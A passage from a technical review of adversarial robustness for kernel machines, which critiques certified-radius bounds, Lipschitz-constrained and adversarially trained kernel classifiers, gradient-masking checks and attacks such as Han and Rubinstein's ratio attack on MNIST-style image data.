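and point i gets the weight 1 + δ‖f‖/|y_i − f(x_i)|. (The paper inverts the fractions behind these two formulas.) The penalty thus adjusts itself to the ratio of noise to signal, which kernel ridge regression has to learn from cross-validation.

Ribeiro and colleagues prove a matching bound on the prediction error. Let σ be the size of the noise and R the RKHS norm of the true function. If δ shrinks like 1/√n, the bound for normalised kernels is of order σR/√n, and δ can be chosen without knowing σ or R. For kernel ridge regression with a penalty also chosen without knowing σ or R, the bound is of order (σ² + R²)/√n, which is about ten times as large when σ is ten times R.

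The adaptation works less well when the true function is not smooth. In one experiment with a Matérn kernel (ν = 5/2), the test error on a smooth target fell as n^−1.08 for both adversarial features and cross-validated ridge regression. On a non-smooth target, it fell as n^−0.37 for adversarial features and n^−0.63 for ridge regression.

An attacker's budget does not shrink as the training set grows, so Ribeiro and colleagues suggest a fixed δ when robustness is the goal. They tested both choices on several small datasets. The table shows results for Abalone, a dataset for predicting the age of a shellfish from eight physical measurements. The score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the mean and negative for anything worse.

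| Training method | No attack | ℓ2 attack of size 0.1 | ℓ∞ attack of size 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression, cross-validated | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Adversarial features, δ proportional to 1/√n | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Adversarial features, δ = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Adversarial features, δ = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Input perturbations, ℓ2 | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.14 |
| Input perturbations, ℓ∞ | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |

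Adversarial features with a small δ barely lower the score on clean data and raise it considerably under attack. The larger δ gives the best score under the strongest attack but lowers the clean score by a third. On a dataset of US crime rates, the default δ raised R² under the ℓ∞ attack from 0.21 to 0.44. On a small diabetes dataset, it raised R² from 0.15 to 0.20, a gain well within the uncertainty.

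Training on input perturbations did surprisingly badly against input perturbations. Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that feature perturbations give an easier optimisation problem. But the input-trained models scored almost exactly the same as ordinary ridge regression, which suggests that this training barely changed them. It is also unclear how large the training perturbations were, because the paper gives 0.05 in the text and 0.1 in the table. Better-tuned training on input perturbations might close much of the gap with training on feature perturbations.

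The paper also lists the size of input perturbation that each δ covers, but the sizes for the Gaussian, exponential and Laplacian kernels are too large because the proof does not square the kernel distance. For the Gaussian kernel, the correct size is √(−ln(1 − δ²/2)/γ), which is the inverted radius with δ in place of the normalised margin m. With γ = 1 and δ = 0.1, this is 0.071, but the paper's formula gives 0.226.

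Ribeiro and colleagues leave classification to future work, but the same calculation goes through for the hinge loss. The worst-case loss at a training point is

max(0, 1 − y_i f(x_i) + δ‖f‖).

If the loss at a training point x_i is zero, then y_i f(x_i) is at least 1 + δ‖f‖, so the normalised margin exceeds δ and the norm certificate applies. On the training points, the objective therefore rewards the normalised margin, which determines the certified radius. Certifying a test point still requires computing its margin.

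### Limiting the slope directly

Cranko and colleagues limit the Lipschitz constant itself. If the loss has Lipschitz constant L as a function of the input, moving every input by up to r raises the average loss by at most rL. They prove that the same penalty, rL, also bounds the increase under a stronger adversary, who only has to keep the average movement below r and can move the inputs that are easiest to attack farther.

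The bound is exact if the loss is convex in the input, but the loss of a Gaussian kernel classifier is not convex. For such losses, the paper limits how far the bound can exceed the true worst case, using the largest convex function that lies below the loss. Because the loss is bounded, that function is a constant, and the limit is the entire penalty rL. The theorem therefore does not show that the bound is close to the true worst case. For that, Cranko and colleagues rely on a simulation with 100 random functions, in which the penalised loss was close to the loss under attack.

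To train with a limit on the slope, we must enforce ‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ L at every input. Checking this bound at random points does not work in high dimensions, because the points are likely to miss the regions where f is steepest. For example, f(x) = ½⟨v, x⟩² has gradient ⟨v, x⟩v, so on the unit ball it is steepest at x = ±v/‖v‖. The chance that a random point lies near either direction falls exponentially with the number of dimensions.

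Cranko and colleagues instead use the fact that each partial derivative g_j = ∂f/∂x_j of a function in the Gaussian RKHS also belongs to that space. By the reproducing property, g_j(x) = ⟨g_j, φ(x)⟩, so

‖∇f(x)‖² = Σ_j ⟨g_j, φ(x)⟩².

The feature vector φ(x) has length 1. Replacing it by an arbitrary vector v of length 1, whether or not any input maps to v, can only increase the maximum:

max over x of ‖∇f(x)‖² ≤ max over ‖v‖ = 1 of Σ_j ⟨g_j, v⟩² = λ_max(GᵀG).

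Here GᵀG is the d × d matrix whose entries are the inner products ⟨g_i, g_j⟩, and λ_max is its largest eigenvalue. The square root of λ_max is a valid Lipschitz constant, which we call the spectral bound. Since the derivatives are linear in the weights α, the constraint λ_max(GᵀG) ≤ L² is convex, and training remains a convex problem.

### Computing the spectral bound

Cranko and colleagues compute the inner products with the Nyström approximation. It replaces each derivative g_j by its projection onto the feature vectors of a set of sample points, which requires only the values of g_j at those points. A projection is never longer than the original vector, so with too few samples the estimate of λ_max is too small, and the constraint can appear to hold when it does not.

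In general, an accurate approximation needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension. The Gaussian kernel avoids this because it is a product of one-dimensional kernels, one per pixel. The off-diagonal entries of GᵀG then have exact formulas, and each diagonal entry needs only a one-dimensional approximation. By the paper's Theorem 3, with high probability, the approximate constraint guarantees λ_max(GᵀG) ≤ L² + ε once the number of samples is of order 1/ε². This number depends on the dimension only through its logarithm. The theorem assumes that a few eigenfunctions capture almost all of the one-dimensional kernel, which the paper proves for Gaussian and periodic kernels.

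For these two kernels, however, the approximation is unnecessary. Cranko and colleagues state that the inner products on the diagonal differ from the kernel's mixed second derivatives, which would be easy to compute. But if a kernel depends only on x − x′, its derivative in one argument is minus its derivative in the other, and the two quantities are equal. For the Gaussian kernel, the whole matrix is

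GᵀG = 2γ‖f‖² I − 4γ² Σ_a Σ_b α_a α_b k(x_a, x_b)(x_a − x_b)(x_a − x_b)ᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix.

The first term of this formula is the square of the norm bound √(2γ)‖f‖, so the spectral bound is smaller than the norm bound only if the double sum is positive in every direction of the input space. In MNIST, some pixels near the corners are black in every training image. All the differences x_a − x_b have zero component in the direction of such a pixel, so only the first term remains. The spectral bound is therefore at least as large as the norm bound for any Gaussian kernel classifier trained on MNIST pixels.

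It can be much larger, because nearby training points with weights of opposite sign make the double sum negative. For the earlier pair of points with γ = 0.02, the classifier's steepest slope is 0.449, the norm bound is 0.451, and the spectral bound is 0.72.

This contradicts Cranko and colleagues' comparison on random functions, in which they found the spectral bound to be smaller. (The 2020 preprint and the published version both give the sizes only in charts.) With 100 centres in 784 dimensions, many directions are at right angles to all the differences between centres, so the argument about black pixels applies to those functions too. The spectral bound came out smaller because Cranko and colleagues don't let the factor √(2γ) in the norm bound fall below 1. At their bandwidth of around 10 on MNIST, the correct factor is about 0.1, so their norm bound is about ten times too large.

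They also report an advantage for a five-layer inverse kernel, which this argument does not cover. For Gaussian kernels on MNIST, though, requiring only ‖f‖ ≤ L/√(2γ) would guarantee the same Lipschitz constant, allow a larger set of classifiers, and take far less computation.

### Experiments with Lipschitz-constrained classifiers

In practice, after each round of training, Cranko and colleagues run a local search for the input where the current classifier is steepest and add the result to the sample. They stop when the steepest slope found is below L. On 400 images of the digits 0 and 1, with L = 3, this greedy selection needed far fewer samples than random selection. The stopping rule does not prove that the slope is below L everywhere, because a local search can miss a steeper point.

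The main experiments used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 45,000 to 54,000 training images each. Cranko and colleagues compared two kernel classifiers, one with a Gaussian kernel and one with a five-layer inverse kernel, to two Parseval networks, whose weight matrices stay close to orthogonal so that no layer can amplify a perturbation much. One network used the ReLU activation and the other used MaxMin, which sorts pairs of values. The attack was projected gradient descent with 100 steps, which repeatedly changes the input to increase the loss and then moves it back inside the permitted ball. Perturbation sizes ranged from 1 to 6 in the ℓ2 norm and from 0.1 to 0.6 in the ℓ∞ norm.

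The Gaussian classifier was more accurate under attack than both networks on all three datasets and for both norms. The inverse kernel was about as accurate as the ReLU network. The paper plots these results as curves and doesn't state the numbers in the text.

On CIFAR-10, a residual network first turned each image into 512 features, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the kernel classifiers took these features as input. The preprint states that the attacks changed them, but the text of the published version omits this detail. The attacks bypassed the residual network, which might turn a tiny change in the pixels into a large change in the features. The CIFAR-10 results therefore do not measure robustness to changes in pixels.

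The limits on the slope were also far too loose to certify perturbations of the sizes tested. For ℓ2 attacks, Cranko and colleagues set L = 100 for every method, which certifies a radius of 0.01 per unit of margin, or 0.007 with the factor of √2 needed for ten classes. Certifying even the smallest attack, of size 1, would require a margin of about 141, but the multi-class hinge loss stops decreasing once the margin reaches 1. For ℓ∞ attacks, the limit was 1,000. A trained classifier may be much flatter than its limit, which would allow a better certificate, but the paper reports no certified radii.

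The evidence for robustness thus rests on attacks, and a Gaussian kernel can make gradient-based attacks fail even when the classifier is not robust. On MNIST the chosen bandwidth was σ = 2, or γ = 0.125. Two images 10 apart then have a kernel value of about 0.000004, so the scores and their gradients nearly vanish far from the training images. In the preprint, Cranko and colleagues explain the Gaussian classifier's advantage by noting that its gradient gives the attacker little information about how to change the class, which is as much a reason to doubt the attack as to trust the classifier.

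They do offer evidence against this suspicion. Larger perturbations succeeded more often, unlimited ones reduced accuracy to a very low level, and attacks with ten steps were much more effective than attacks with one. With an ℓ2 budget of 8, the attack turned all ten images in a random MNIST sample into every other digit, and the results looked like the target digits to people. These checks show that the gradient helps find successful perturbations when the budget is large. They don't rule out smaller successful perturbations that the attack missed and a gradient-free attack might have found.

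### MARK: training on a linear approximation

The most recent method, MARK, is part of the study by Yadav and colleagues. It trains against input perturbations but replaces the difficult search for the worst one with a linear approximation. Near a training point,

f(x_i + δ) ≈ f(x_i) + ⟨∇f(x_i), δ⟩.

Under this approximation, an ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε lowers the score by at most ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. If the loss has Lipschitz constant 1 in the score, the worst-case loss is at most the ordinary loss plus ε‖∇f(x_i)‖₁. The added term penalises the gradient at the training points, as cross-Lipschitz regularisation does, but uses the gradient's norm instead of its square.

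The gradient also changes the form of the solution. The usual representer theorem assumes that the objective depends on f only through its values at the training points. Here it also depends on the gradients, and each partial derivative of f at x_i is the inner product of f with the corresponding derivative of the kernel. Any part of f at right angles to all these functions would increase the norm without affecting the loss, so the best f has the form

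f = Σ_i α_i k(x_i, ·) + Σ_i Σ_j β_ij ∂k(x_i, ·)/∂x_ij,

where x_ij is pixel j of training image i. The extra terms let the classifier adjust its slope at a training point separately from its value. They also multiply the number of coefficients. With 60,000 images of 784 pixels, there are 47 million per score function instead of 60,000. The norm involves the kernel's mixed second derivatives, which form a 784 × 784 block for every pair of images.

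Yadav and colleagues obtain a convex problem for two classes, but with more classes they minimise a convex function over rank-1 matrices. These matrices do not form a convex set, so the iterative algorithm they use may not find the best solution. They report that the training makes kernel machines more resistant to strong attacks.

MARK gives no certificate because a linear approximation can underestimate what a perturbation does. The loss covers only the training points, and even there it ignores how the gradient changes nearby. For a Gaussian kernel, the RKHS norm limits this error. The second derivative of f in any direction is at most 2√3 γ‖f‖, so

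|f(x + δ) − f(x) − ⟨∇f(x), δ⟩| ≤ √3 γ‖f‖ ‖δ‖².

Yadav and colleagues trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which allows perturbations of Euclidean length up to 0.88 on a 784-pixel image. With γ = 0.02, the error can then reach 0.027‖f‖, more than half the margin at a point with m = 0.05.

The same inequality can supply the missing certificate after training. For a binary classifier without offset, the decision at x cannot change within any distance r for which

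‖∇f(x)‖ r + √3 γ‖f‖ r² < |f(x)|.

With γ = 0.02 and m = 0.05, this certifies a radius of 1.20 if the gradient at x is zero, compared with 0.25 from the norm alone. If the gradient is as steep as the norm allows, the radius is 0.24, slightly below 0.25. A method that flattens the score around the data could increase the certified radius almost fivefold at some inputs, if the flatness carries over from training to test images and the norm does not grow.

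## Why the certificates are loose on images

For kernel classifiers on MNIST, Hein and Andriushchenko measured mean attack radii 33 to 69 times the mean certified radii. Part of that gap came from bounding the kernel terms one at a time. The norm certificate avoids this loss but has others, which can be bigger on a large image dataset. We can calculate these other losses exactly for an artificial dataset with enough symmetry.

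### A norm that grows with the training set

Take n training images, every two of them a distance D apart, half with label +1 and half with label −1, and fit all the labels exactly with a Gaussian kernel. Every off-diagonal entry of K equals q = exp(−γD²). Since the labels add up to zero, Ky = (1 − q)y. The weights are therefore α = y/(1 − q), and the squared norm is

‖f‖² = yᵀK⁻¹y = n/(1 − q).

Let n = 60,000, D = 6 and γ = 15/36, or about 0.42. Then q is about 0.0000003, K is nearly the identity matrix, and the norm is √n, or 245. The score at a training image is 1, so the normalised margin is 0.0041 and the certified radius is

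1/√(2γn) = 0.0045.

On the straight line from a training image x to any image of the other class, the score reaches zero exactly halfway, at a distance of 3. An attacker can reach a score of zero over a slightly shorter distance by moving away from x while also moving slightly towards all 30,000 images of the other class and away from the rest of x's own class. The shortest such path has length 2.5, so the certificate is about 560 times too small. With a narrower kernel, the additional movement no longer shortens the path, and the exact distance is D/2.

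The classifier consists of 60,000 separate bumps, each adding about 1 to the squared norm, so its norm is about 245. Only one bump noticeably affects the score near x, but the certificate has to hold for every function with norm 245 and score 1 at x, including one that concentrates its whole norm in a steep slope next to x. Adding distant training images therefore lowers the certified radius even if the decision boundary near x doesn't move.

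Certificates that use more information about the classifier recover most of the loss:

| Information used | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| Score at x and RKHS norm | 0.0045 |
| Score and gradient at x, with the norm limiting the curvature | 0.075 |
| Each kernel term at its worst within the ball | 0.94 |
| Score at x and the steepest slope anywhere | 1.8 |
| Exact distance to the boundary | 2.5 |

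The second row uses the inequality derived above for classifiers trained with MARK. The third row bounds each term of the score separately. Within distance r of x, the bump at x is at least exp(−γr²), each of the 30,000 opposing bumps is at most exp(−γ(D − r)²), and the other bumps of x's class cannot be negative. The score therefore stays positive while γ(D² − 2Dr) > ln 30,000, which holds up to r = 0.94. This bound needs only one kernel value per training image. It works well here because the bumps hardly overlap and so cancel little.

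The steepest slope of this classifier is about 0.55, the same as that of a single bump. The norm bound allows a slope about 400 times as large, which accounts for nearly all of the gap between the certified distance and the exact one. The remaining factor of 1.4 is the gap that would be left if the certificate used the actual steepest slope.

### How real images differ from the example

No image dataset has this structure, because at most 785 points in 784 dimensions can all be the same distance apart, and real images have neighbours, most of which share their label. Suppose instead that the 60,000 images form 6,000 groups of ten, with one label per group, a kernel value of 0.5 within each group and practically zero between groups. Each group then adds 10/(1 + 9 × 0.5) = 1.8 to the squared norm instead of 10. The norm falls from 245 to 104, and the certified radius more than doubles, to 0.0105.

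Ambiguous images instead increase the squared norm. A pair with different labels and a kernel value of 0.98 adds 100. If 2 percent of the images formed such pairs, they would add as much as the other 98 percent combined, even if all the others were isolated.

The certificates are loose even when the classifier does not interpolate the training data exactly. For any function f, however we train it, the squared normalised margins at n images add up to at most the largest eigenvalue of those images' kernel matrix, because each normalised margin is the inner product of a feature vector with the unit vector f/‖f‖. If the kernel treats the images as unrelated, the largest eigenvalue is about 1, and the root-mean-square normalised margin over 10,000 test images cannot exceed about 0.01. Raising that limit requires a kernel that assigns high similarity to many pairs of images, since a stronger penalty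 on the norm leaves the limit unchanged.

Test images also have smaller scores than training images. With the narrow kernel from the example, suppose a test image is at distance 4 from one training image of its own class and 6 from one of the other class, those two images are 6 apart, and all the others are too far away to matter. The test image's score is 0.0013, so with a norm of 245 the certified radius is 0.000006. But the decision depends only on which of the two training images is nearer, and the boundary is 1.67 away. A narrow kernel makes scores tiny away from the training data, but the decision does not become correspondingly fragile, because the competing scores are tiny too.

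### Directions that no pixel change can take

The norm bound also assumes that a change to the image can move its feature vector in the direction that lowers the score fastest. For a Gaussian kernel, a small change in d pixels can only move φ(x) in d directions, one for each pixel. These directions are at right angles to each other and to φ(x), which splits the squared norm into three parts:

‖f‖² = f(x)² + ‖∇f(x)‖²/(2γ) + remainder.

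The remainder does not affect how the score responds to very small changes at x, but the certificate is computed as if all of it could contribute to the slope. In the example with 60,000 equidistant images, the first part is 1, the second is less than a ten-millionth, and the remainder is 59,999.

That example is extreme because its classifier is almost flat at the training images. For a rough estimate in a more ordinary case, suppose f points in a random direction in a 60,000-dimensional space that includes the 784 pixel directions. The pixel directions would contain about 1.3 percent of f's squared length, so the slope at x would be about 9 times smaller than the norm bound.

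The remainder still matters for larger changes. The feature vectors of all possible images form a curved surface, so the directions in which an attacker can move the feature vector change as the image changes. This is why the second row of the table reaches only 0.075.

The same looseness affects the spectral bound of Cranko and colleagues. It also affects training methods that defend against every point in a ball in feature space, which Yadav and colleagues think are often too conservative.

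### The bandwidth trade-off

A wider bandwidth reduces the kernel constant √(2γ), but it also changes the norm. At a training image that the classifier fits exactly, the certified radius is

1/√(2γ · yᵀK⁻¹y).

Let λ_i be the eigenvalues of K and u_i its unit eigenvectors, so that yᵀK⁻¹y = Σ (u_iᵀy)²/λ_i. The eigenvalues of a Gaussian kernel matrix add up to n. With a narrow kernel they are all close to 1. As the kernel widens, one eigenvalue approaches n and the others approach zero, so K becomes ill-conditioned. Any component of y along an eigenvector with a small eigenvalue then adds a great deal to the norm. Labels that vary smoothly across the data add little because they lie mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. An image whose label differs from those of its neighbours gives y a component along the eigenvectors with small eigenvalues.

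In the equidistant example, the squared certified radius is (1 − exp(−γD²))/(2γn), which grows as γ shrinks but never exceeds D²/(2n). The next table gives the certified radius and the exact distance for 60,000 images with D = 6.

| γ | Kernel value between images | RKHS norm | Certified radius | Exact distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | about 10⁻¹³ | 245 | 0.0032 | 3.0 |
| 0.42 | 0.0000003 | 245 | 0.0045 | 2.5 |
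| 0.14 | 0.007 | 246 | 0.0077 | 0.45 |
| 0.028 | 0.37 | 308 | 0.014 | 0.030 |
| 0.0028 | 0.90 | 794 | 0.017 | 0.018 |

Widening the kernel makes the certificate five times larger and nearly exact, but only because the classifier becomes about 165 times more fragile. In the limit, it is a linear classifier that weighs all 60,000 images at once, and its boundary passes within 0.017 of every training image. Choosing the bandwidth to maximise the certified radius would select the least robust classifier in the table.

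Real data may behave differently. When neighbouring images share labels, a moderately wide kernel can reduce the norm, as it did for the groups of ten. But the equidistant example shows that a classifier with a larger certified radius can have a smaller distance to the boundary, so comparing certificates across bandwidths is not a reliable way to compare robustness.

### Distances between images in pixels

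A classifier can't be robust beyond half the distance between two images that it has to tell apart, so if digits of different classes were very close together, small certificates would be correct. In *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, Han and Rubinstein (2017) trained support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel on pairs of MNIST digits and measured the distance from each support vector to the nearest support vector of the other class. They report the share of these distances that are at most 2/√γ, so each value of γ gives one point of the distribution.

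For the digits 3 and 4, less than half a percent of the distances were below 5.7, between 62 and 80 percent were below 8.9, and at least 97 percent were below 10.7. The digits 1 and 2 are closer, with 35 percent of the distances below 5.7 for one of the two classes. These figures describe the data only approximately, because each threshold belongs to a different classifier with its own support vectors.

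Halved, these distances are roughly 3 to 5 for most support vectors. The mean attack radii of Hein and Andriushchenko are 1.9 to 3.1, so the attacked classifiers come within a factor of about two of what the spacing of the data allows. The best mean certified radius, 0.058, is at least 50 times smaller than the halved distances. The closeness of the classes therefore explains very little of the gap.

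Pixel distance also causes trouble through the kernel. If a vertical stroke 20 pixels high and two pixels wide shifts sideways by one pixel, twenty pixels turn off and twenty turn on. The image has moved by √40, or 6.3, which is farther than some 1s are from the nearest 2, though a person would see no important change. A Gaussian kernel with γ = 0.125 gives the two images a similarity of 0.007, so a bump centered on one is almost zero at the other. Each image therefore needs its own bump, and each bump adds to the norm.

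If a kernel gave a value of 0.5 to any two images of the same class and 0 to any two of different classes, the norm of the exact fit for two classes of 30,000 images each would be 2 instead of 245. With the same kernel constant as in the equidistant example, the certified radius would be 0.55, about 120 times as large. Such a kernel would already contain the answer to the classification problem, so it only serves to show the limit. But the comparison shows that most of the loss arises because the kernel gives low values to similar images.

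### How kernel machines fare under attack

Kernel classifiers may be much more robust than their certificates guarantee. Yadav and colleagues tested this by training kernel ridge regression, kernel logistic regression and support vector machines with Gaussian and Laplacian kernels, then attacking them. They compared these models with fully connected networks and two convolutional networks, the small LeNet and the much larger WideResNet. The main datasets were FashionMNIST, KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and QMNIST (digits closely related to MNIST). They selected each model for its accuracy on unaltered validation images.

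The main attacks were projected gradient descent with 100 steps and AutoPGD, a version that adjusts its step size automatically. Both are designed to increase the cross-entropy loss, and Yadav and colleagues report the lower of the two accuracies. The table below gives accuracy in percent under projected gradient descent for models without adversarial training.

| Model | FashionMNIST, no attack | FashionMNIST, 8/255 | KMNIST, no attack | KMNIST, 8/255 | KMNIST, 20/255 |
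|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 93.6 | 0.0 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 30.7 |
| LeNet | 90.5 | 26.9 | 95.5 | 87.3 | 57.6 |
| Gaussian support vector machine | 89.6 | 50.7 | 93.1 | 83.0 | 49.5 |
| Laplacian support vector machine | 90.0 | 69.1 | 90.5 | 82.9 | 60.4 |
| Laplacian ridge regression | 90.3 | 66.3 | 92.6 | 86.7 | 69.5 |
| Laplacian logistic regression | 88.2 | 73.0 | 92.3 | 85.1 | 62.6 |

Under attack, the kernel machines are far more accurate than the networks on FashionMNIST, but on KMNIST the ranking depends on the size of the attack. At 8/255 both networks are more accurate than every kernel machine in the table, and WideResNet leads by more than 8 points. By 20/255 WideResNet is last, although LeNet still beats the Gaussian support vector machine. The claim that kernel machines are more robust than networks therefore applies mainly to larger perturbations, where the accuracy of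 kernel machines falls more gradually.

On KMNIST, Gaussian logistic regression kept 73.4 percent accuracy under ℓ∞ perturbations of size 40/255, while an adversarially trained LeNet kept 28.0 percent and an adversarially trained fully connected network 20.1 percent. Yadav and colleagues estimate that, for the median KMNIST image, the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction of a kernel logistic regression model is nearly twice as large as for either network.

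The norm certificate could not confirm such a result even if it were true. On a 784-pixel image, an ℓ∞ perturbation of 40/255 can have a Euclidean length of 4.4. With a length scale of 2 (γ = 0.125), the angular formula requires a normalised margin of 0.996 to certify that distance, so the classifier must be almost a single bump centred on the image. Two images of the same class could both have such a margin only if they were within 0.36 of each other, and almost no pair of test images is that close.

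The comparison also has weaknesses. Yadav and colleagues trained the KMNIST networks against perturbations of 16/255 but compared them at 40/255, which is two and a half times as large. Adversarial training often gives little protection beyond the perturbation size used in training. The results for the Gaussian support vector machine at 40/255 are also inconsistent, with 16.2 percent in the text and 3.9 percent in the appendix.

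Gaussian ridge regression kept only 12.5 percent under the same attack. It uses the same kernel as the logistic model that kept 73.4 percent, so the kernel alone cannot explain the robustness. The training differed in more than the loss. For ridge regression, Yadav and colleagues tuned the length scale and the norm penalty and solved a linear system. For logistic regression, they tuned the length scale and the learning rate, so the number and size of the training steps may have limited how closely the model fitted the data. A looser fit could have produced a smoother classifier, which would be consistent with the logistic model's lower accuracy on unaltered images (87.0 percent on FashionMNIST, compared with 90.5 percent for LeNet). Alternatively, the attack may have worked less well on the logistic model.

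### Narrow kernels and attacks that fail

Yadav and colleagues also varied the kernel in experiments with ridge regression. With a Laplacian kernel, shorter length scales generally gave higher accuracy under strong attacks but somewhat lower accuracy on unaltered images. They summarise the Gaussian results the same way, but in their appendix they describe these results as less regular and dependent on the dataset. Less smooth Matérn kernels were more robust on KMNIST, QMNIST and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), but there was no clear pattern on FashionMNIST.

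The kernel constant alone would suggest the opposite, because it grows as the length scale shrinks and doesn't exist for the Laplacian kernel. Both results can still be real. In the equidistant example, the narrowest kernels had the smallest certificates but the most distant boundaries. The smoothness result is possible because a trained Laplacian classifier has cusps only at its training images, and test images usually lie some distance from them. The certificate is weak because other functions in the same RKHS could have a cusp right next to the test image.

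The alternative explanation is that narrow kernels make the attacks fail. Han and Rubinstein studied this in 2017 by attacking Gaussian support vector machines with at most 30 steps of gradient descent on the score. For turning a 3 into a 4, the success rate fell from 100 percent at γ = 0.01 to 53 percent at γ = 0.05 and 5 percent at γ = 0.5, while test accuracy stayed at or above 99.5 percent. They could predict the drop from the share of support vectors that had a support vector of the other class within 2/√γ.

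An example with two bumps shows why the attack fails. Let f₁ be a bump at x₁, an image of the current class, and f₂ a bump at x₂, an image of the other class. Gradient descent on f₁ moves the input directly away from x₁, but not necessarily closer to x₂. With a narrow kernel, the input can end up where both scores are practically zero and the gradient is not useful. Descending on f₁ − f₂ hardly helps, because when f₂ is tiny, its gradient is usually tiny too.

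Han and Rubinstein therefore designed an attack that descends on the ratio f₁/f₂. For the two bumps, the gradient of the ratio is

∇(f₁/f₂) = 2γ (f₁/f₂)(x₁ − x₂),

so each step heads from x₁ towards x₂, wherever the input is and however small the scores are. On ten-class MNIST with γ = 0.5, the ordinary attack had succeeded on about 24 percent of the images. The ratio attack succeeded on all of them, and it did so for every γ they tried between 0.01 and 10. The average total change in pixel values was about 18, slightly less than the 19 to 21 that the same attack needed against linear classifiers. The apparent robustness of the narrow kernel had disappeared entirely.

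The ratio attack needs a positive score for the rival class. On USPS, another set of digits, that score was always negative, and the success rate rose only from 38 to 71 percent. The attack does not apply to Han and Rubinstein's two-class models, so the steep drop in those experiments has not been tested in the same way. They caution that they are not suggesting that a larger γ makes a classifier robust.

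Yadav and colleagues cite this work for its finding that less smooth kernels resist gradient attacks, but they did not run the ratio attack. Their own attacks use the cross-entropy loss, which depends on differences between scores, and Han and Rubinstein argue that these differences have the same flaw as a single score. Yadav and colleagues tried several length scales for logistic regression, including 1, which corresponds to γ = 0.5. The KMNIST experiment would be worth repeating with an attack on the ratio.

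### Checks for gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients are misleading to an attack but the model is not robust. Yadav and colleagues checked for it with SPSA, an attack that does not use the model's gradient. SPSA makes a small random change to all pixels, compares the resulting loss with the loss after the opposite change, and averages several such comparisons to estimate the gradient. If SPSA succeeds more often than projected gradient descent, which uses the true gradient, then the true gradient must have been misleading.

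Projected gradient descent can overstate the robustness of random feature classifiers for the Laplacian kernel, which approximate the kernel with a finite number of randomly chosen waves. On KMNIST, one such model with 50,000 features kept 84.6 percent accuracy under projected gradient descent at 8/255, but only 30.1 percent under SPSA. At 55/255, it kept 59.4 percent under projected gradient descent and 8.0 percent under SPSA. Yadav and colleagues attribute the difference to the waves' frequencies, which are occasionally extremely high for this kernel. Very rapid ripples in the score can dominate the gradient at a point, so that it gives little information about the score's overall trend.

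For the full kernel machines, SPSA was always the weaker attack, and Yadav and colleagues conclude that there was no gradient masking. The check is not that decisive, because SPSA probes the loss with steps of at most 0.001 per pixel and so also uses only information from the immediate neighbourhood of the input. If the direction of steepest ascent leads into an empty region, both attacks will follow it. The published SPSA results for Gaussian logistic regression cover FashionMNIST and QMNIST but not KMNIST, where the model achieved its 73.4 percent.

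The way accuracy falls as the attack grows gives another hint. On FashionMNIST, the accuracy of the Laplacian support vector machine dropped from 12.7 percent at 32/255 to 0.3 percent at 55/255, while that of Laplacian logistic regression dropped only from 33.8 to 26.0 percent. Accuracy that levels off well above zero can mean that some images are unusually robust, but it is also a common sign that the attack has stopped making progress. The attacks on the support vector machines were clearly working at 55/255, since accuracy fell almost to zero.

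### Earlier doubts and harder datasets

In *Adversarial Examples in Simpler Settings*, Wang (2021) found that kernel classifiers and neural networks are non-robust in similar ways. Wang's theoretical results also suggest that accuracy and robustness are more likely than not to conflict, and that a robust classifier therefore requires either a suitable family of models or training aimed at robustness. Yadav and colleagues describe Wang's experiments as using linear and Gaussian kernels, and respond that Gaussian kernels are robust with proper tuning and that Laplacian kernels are too.

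The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because a kernel machine can be more robust than an ordinary network and still be easy to fool. On FashionMNIST, the accuracy of Yadav and colleagues' Gaussian support vector machine fell from 89.6 percent to 8.3 percent at a perturbation of 20/255, compared with 0.2 percent for LeNet.

The advantage also shrinks on harder images. For CIFAR-10, Yadav and colleagues tested only five pairs of classes, and kernel machines beat fully connected networks on four of them, by at most 4 percentage points. They say in their summary that kernel machines were also consistently more robust than convolutional networks, but in their detailed results LeNet was about as robust as kernel machines under ℓ2 attacks and more robust under ℓ∞ attacks.

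On SVHN, the best model overall was a recursive feature machine, a kernel method that repeatedly reweights the pixels according to the classifier's gradients. Reweighting raised the accuracy of a Gaussian kernel machine on unaltered images from 62.6 to 82.5 percent. At 8/255, however, accuracy was 34.4 percent for the original machine and 21.3 percent for the reweighted one. Learning which pixels matter made the kernel a better measure of similarity for classification, but also made the classifier more sensitive to changes in those pixels.

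## Deep networks treated as functions in an RKHS

A Gaussian kernel on pixels gives a stroke and the same stroke shifted by one pixel a similarity close to zero, which is one reason its certificates are so loose on images. Convolutional networks are less sensitive to small shifts because they process an image in small patches and average over neighbouring positions. *Group Invariance, Stability to Deformations, and Complexity of Deep Convolutional Representations* (Bietti and Mairal, 2017) constructs a kernel that also uses patches and local averaging, and shows that the kernel's RKHS contains a class of convolutional networks. These networks therefore have RKHS norms, so the norm certificate applies to them in principle.

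### A kernel with layers

The kernel computes an image's feature vector in several layers, each with three steps:

1. Patch extraction collects the patch around every position in the previous layer's output. A scaling factor compensates for the overlap between patches, so the total length stays the same.
2. Kernel mapping replaces each patch z with its feature vector φ(z) for the kernel K(z, z′) = ‖z‖‖z′‖ κ(u), where u is the cosine of the angle between the two patches. The function κ is a power series with no negative coefficients, and both its value and its slope at u = 1 are 1. One example is κ(u) = 1/(2 − u).
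3. Pooling averages the feature vectors of neighbouring positions, with Gaussian weights.

The kernel value for two images is the inner product of their outputs from the last layer.

None of these steps can move two images further apart. Patch extraction and pooling are linear and never lengthen a vector. For the kernel mapping, the slope of κ never exceeds 1, so κ(u) ≥ u and K(z, z′) ≥ ⟨z, z′⟩. Therefore

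‖φ(z) − φ(z′)‖² = ‖z‖² + ‖z′‖² − 2K(z, z′) ≤ ‖z − z′‖².

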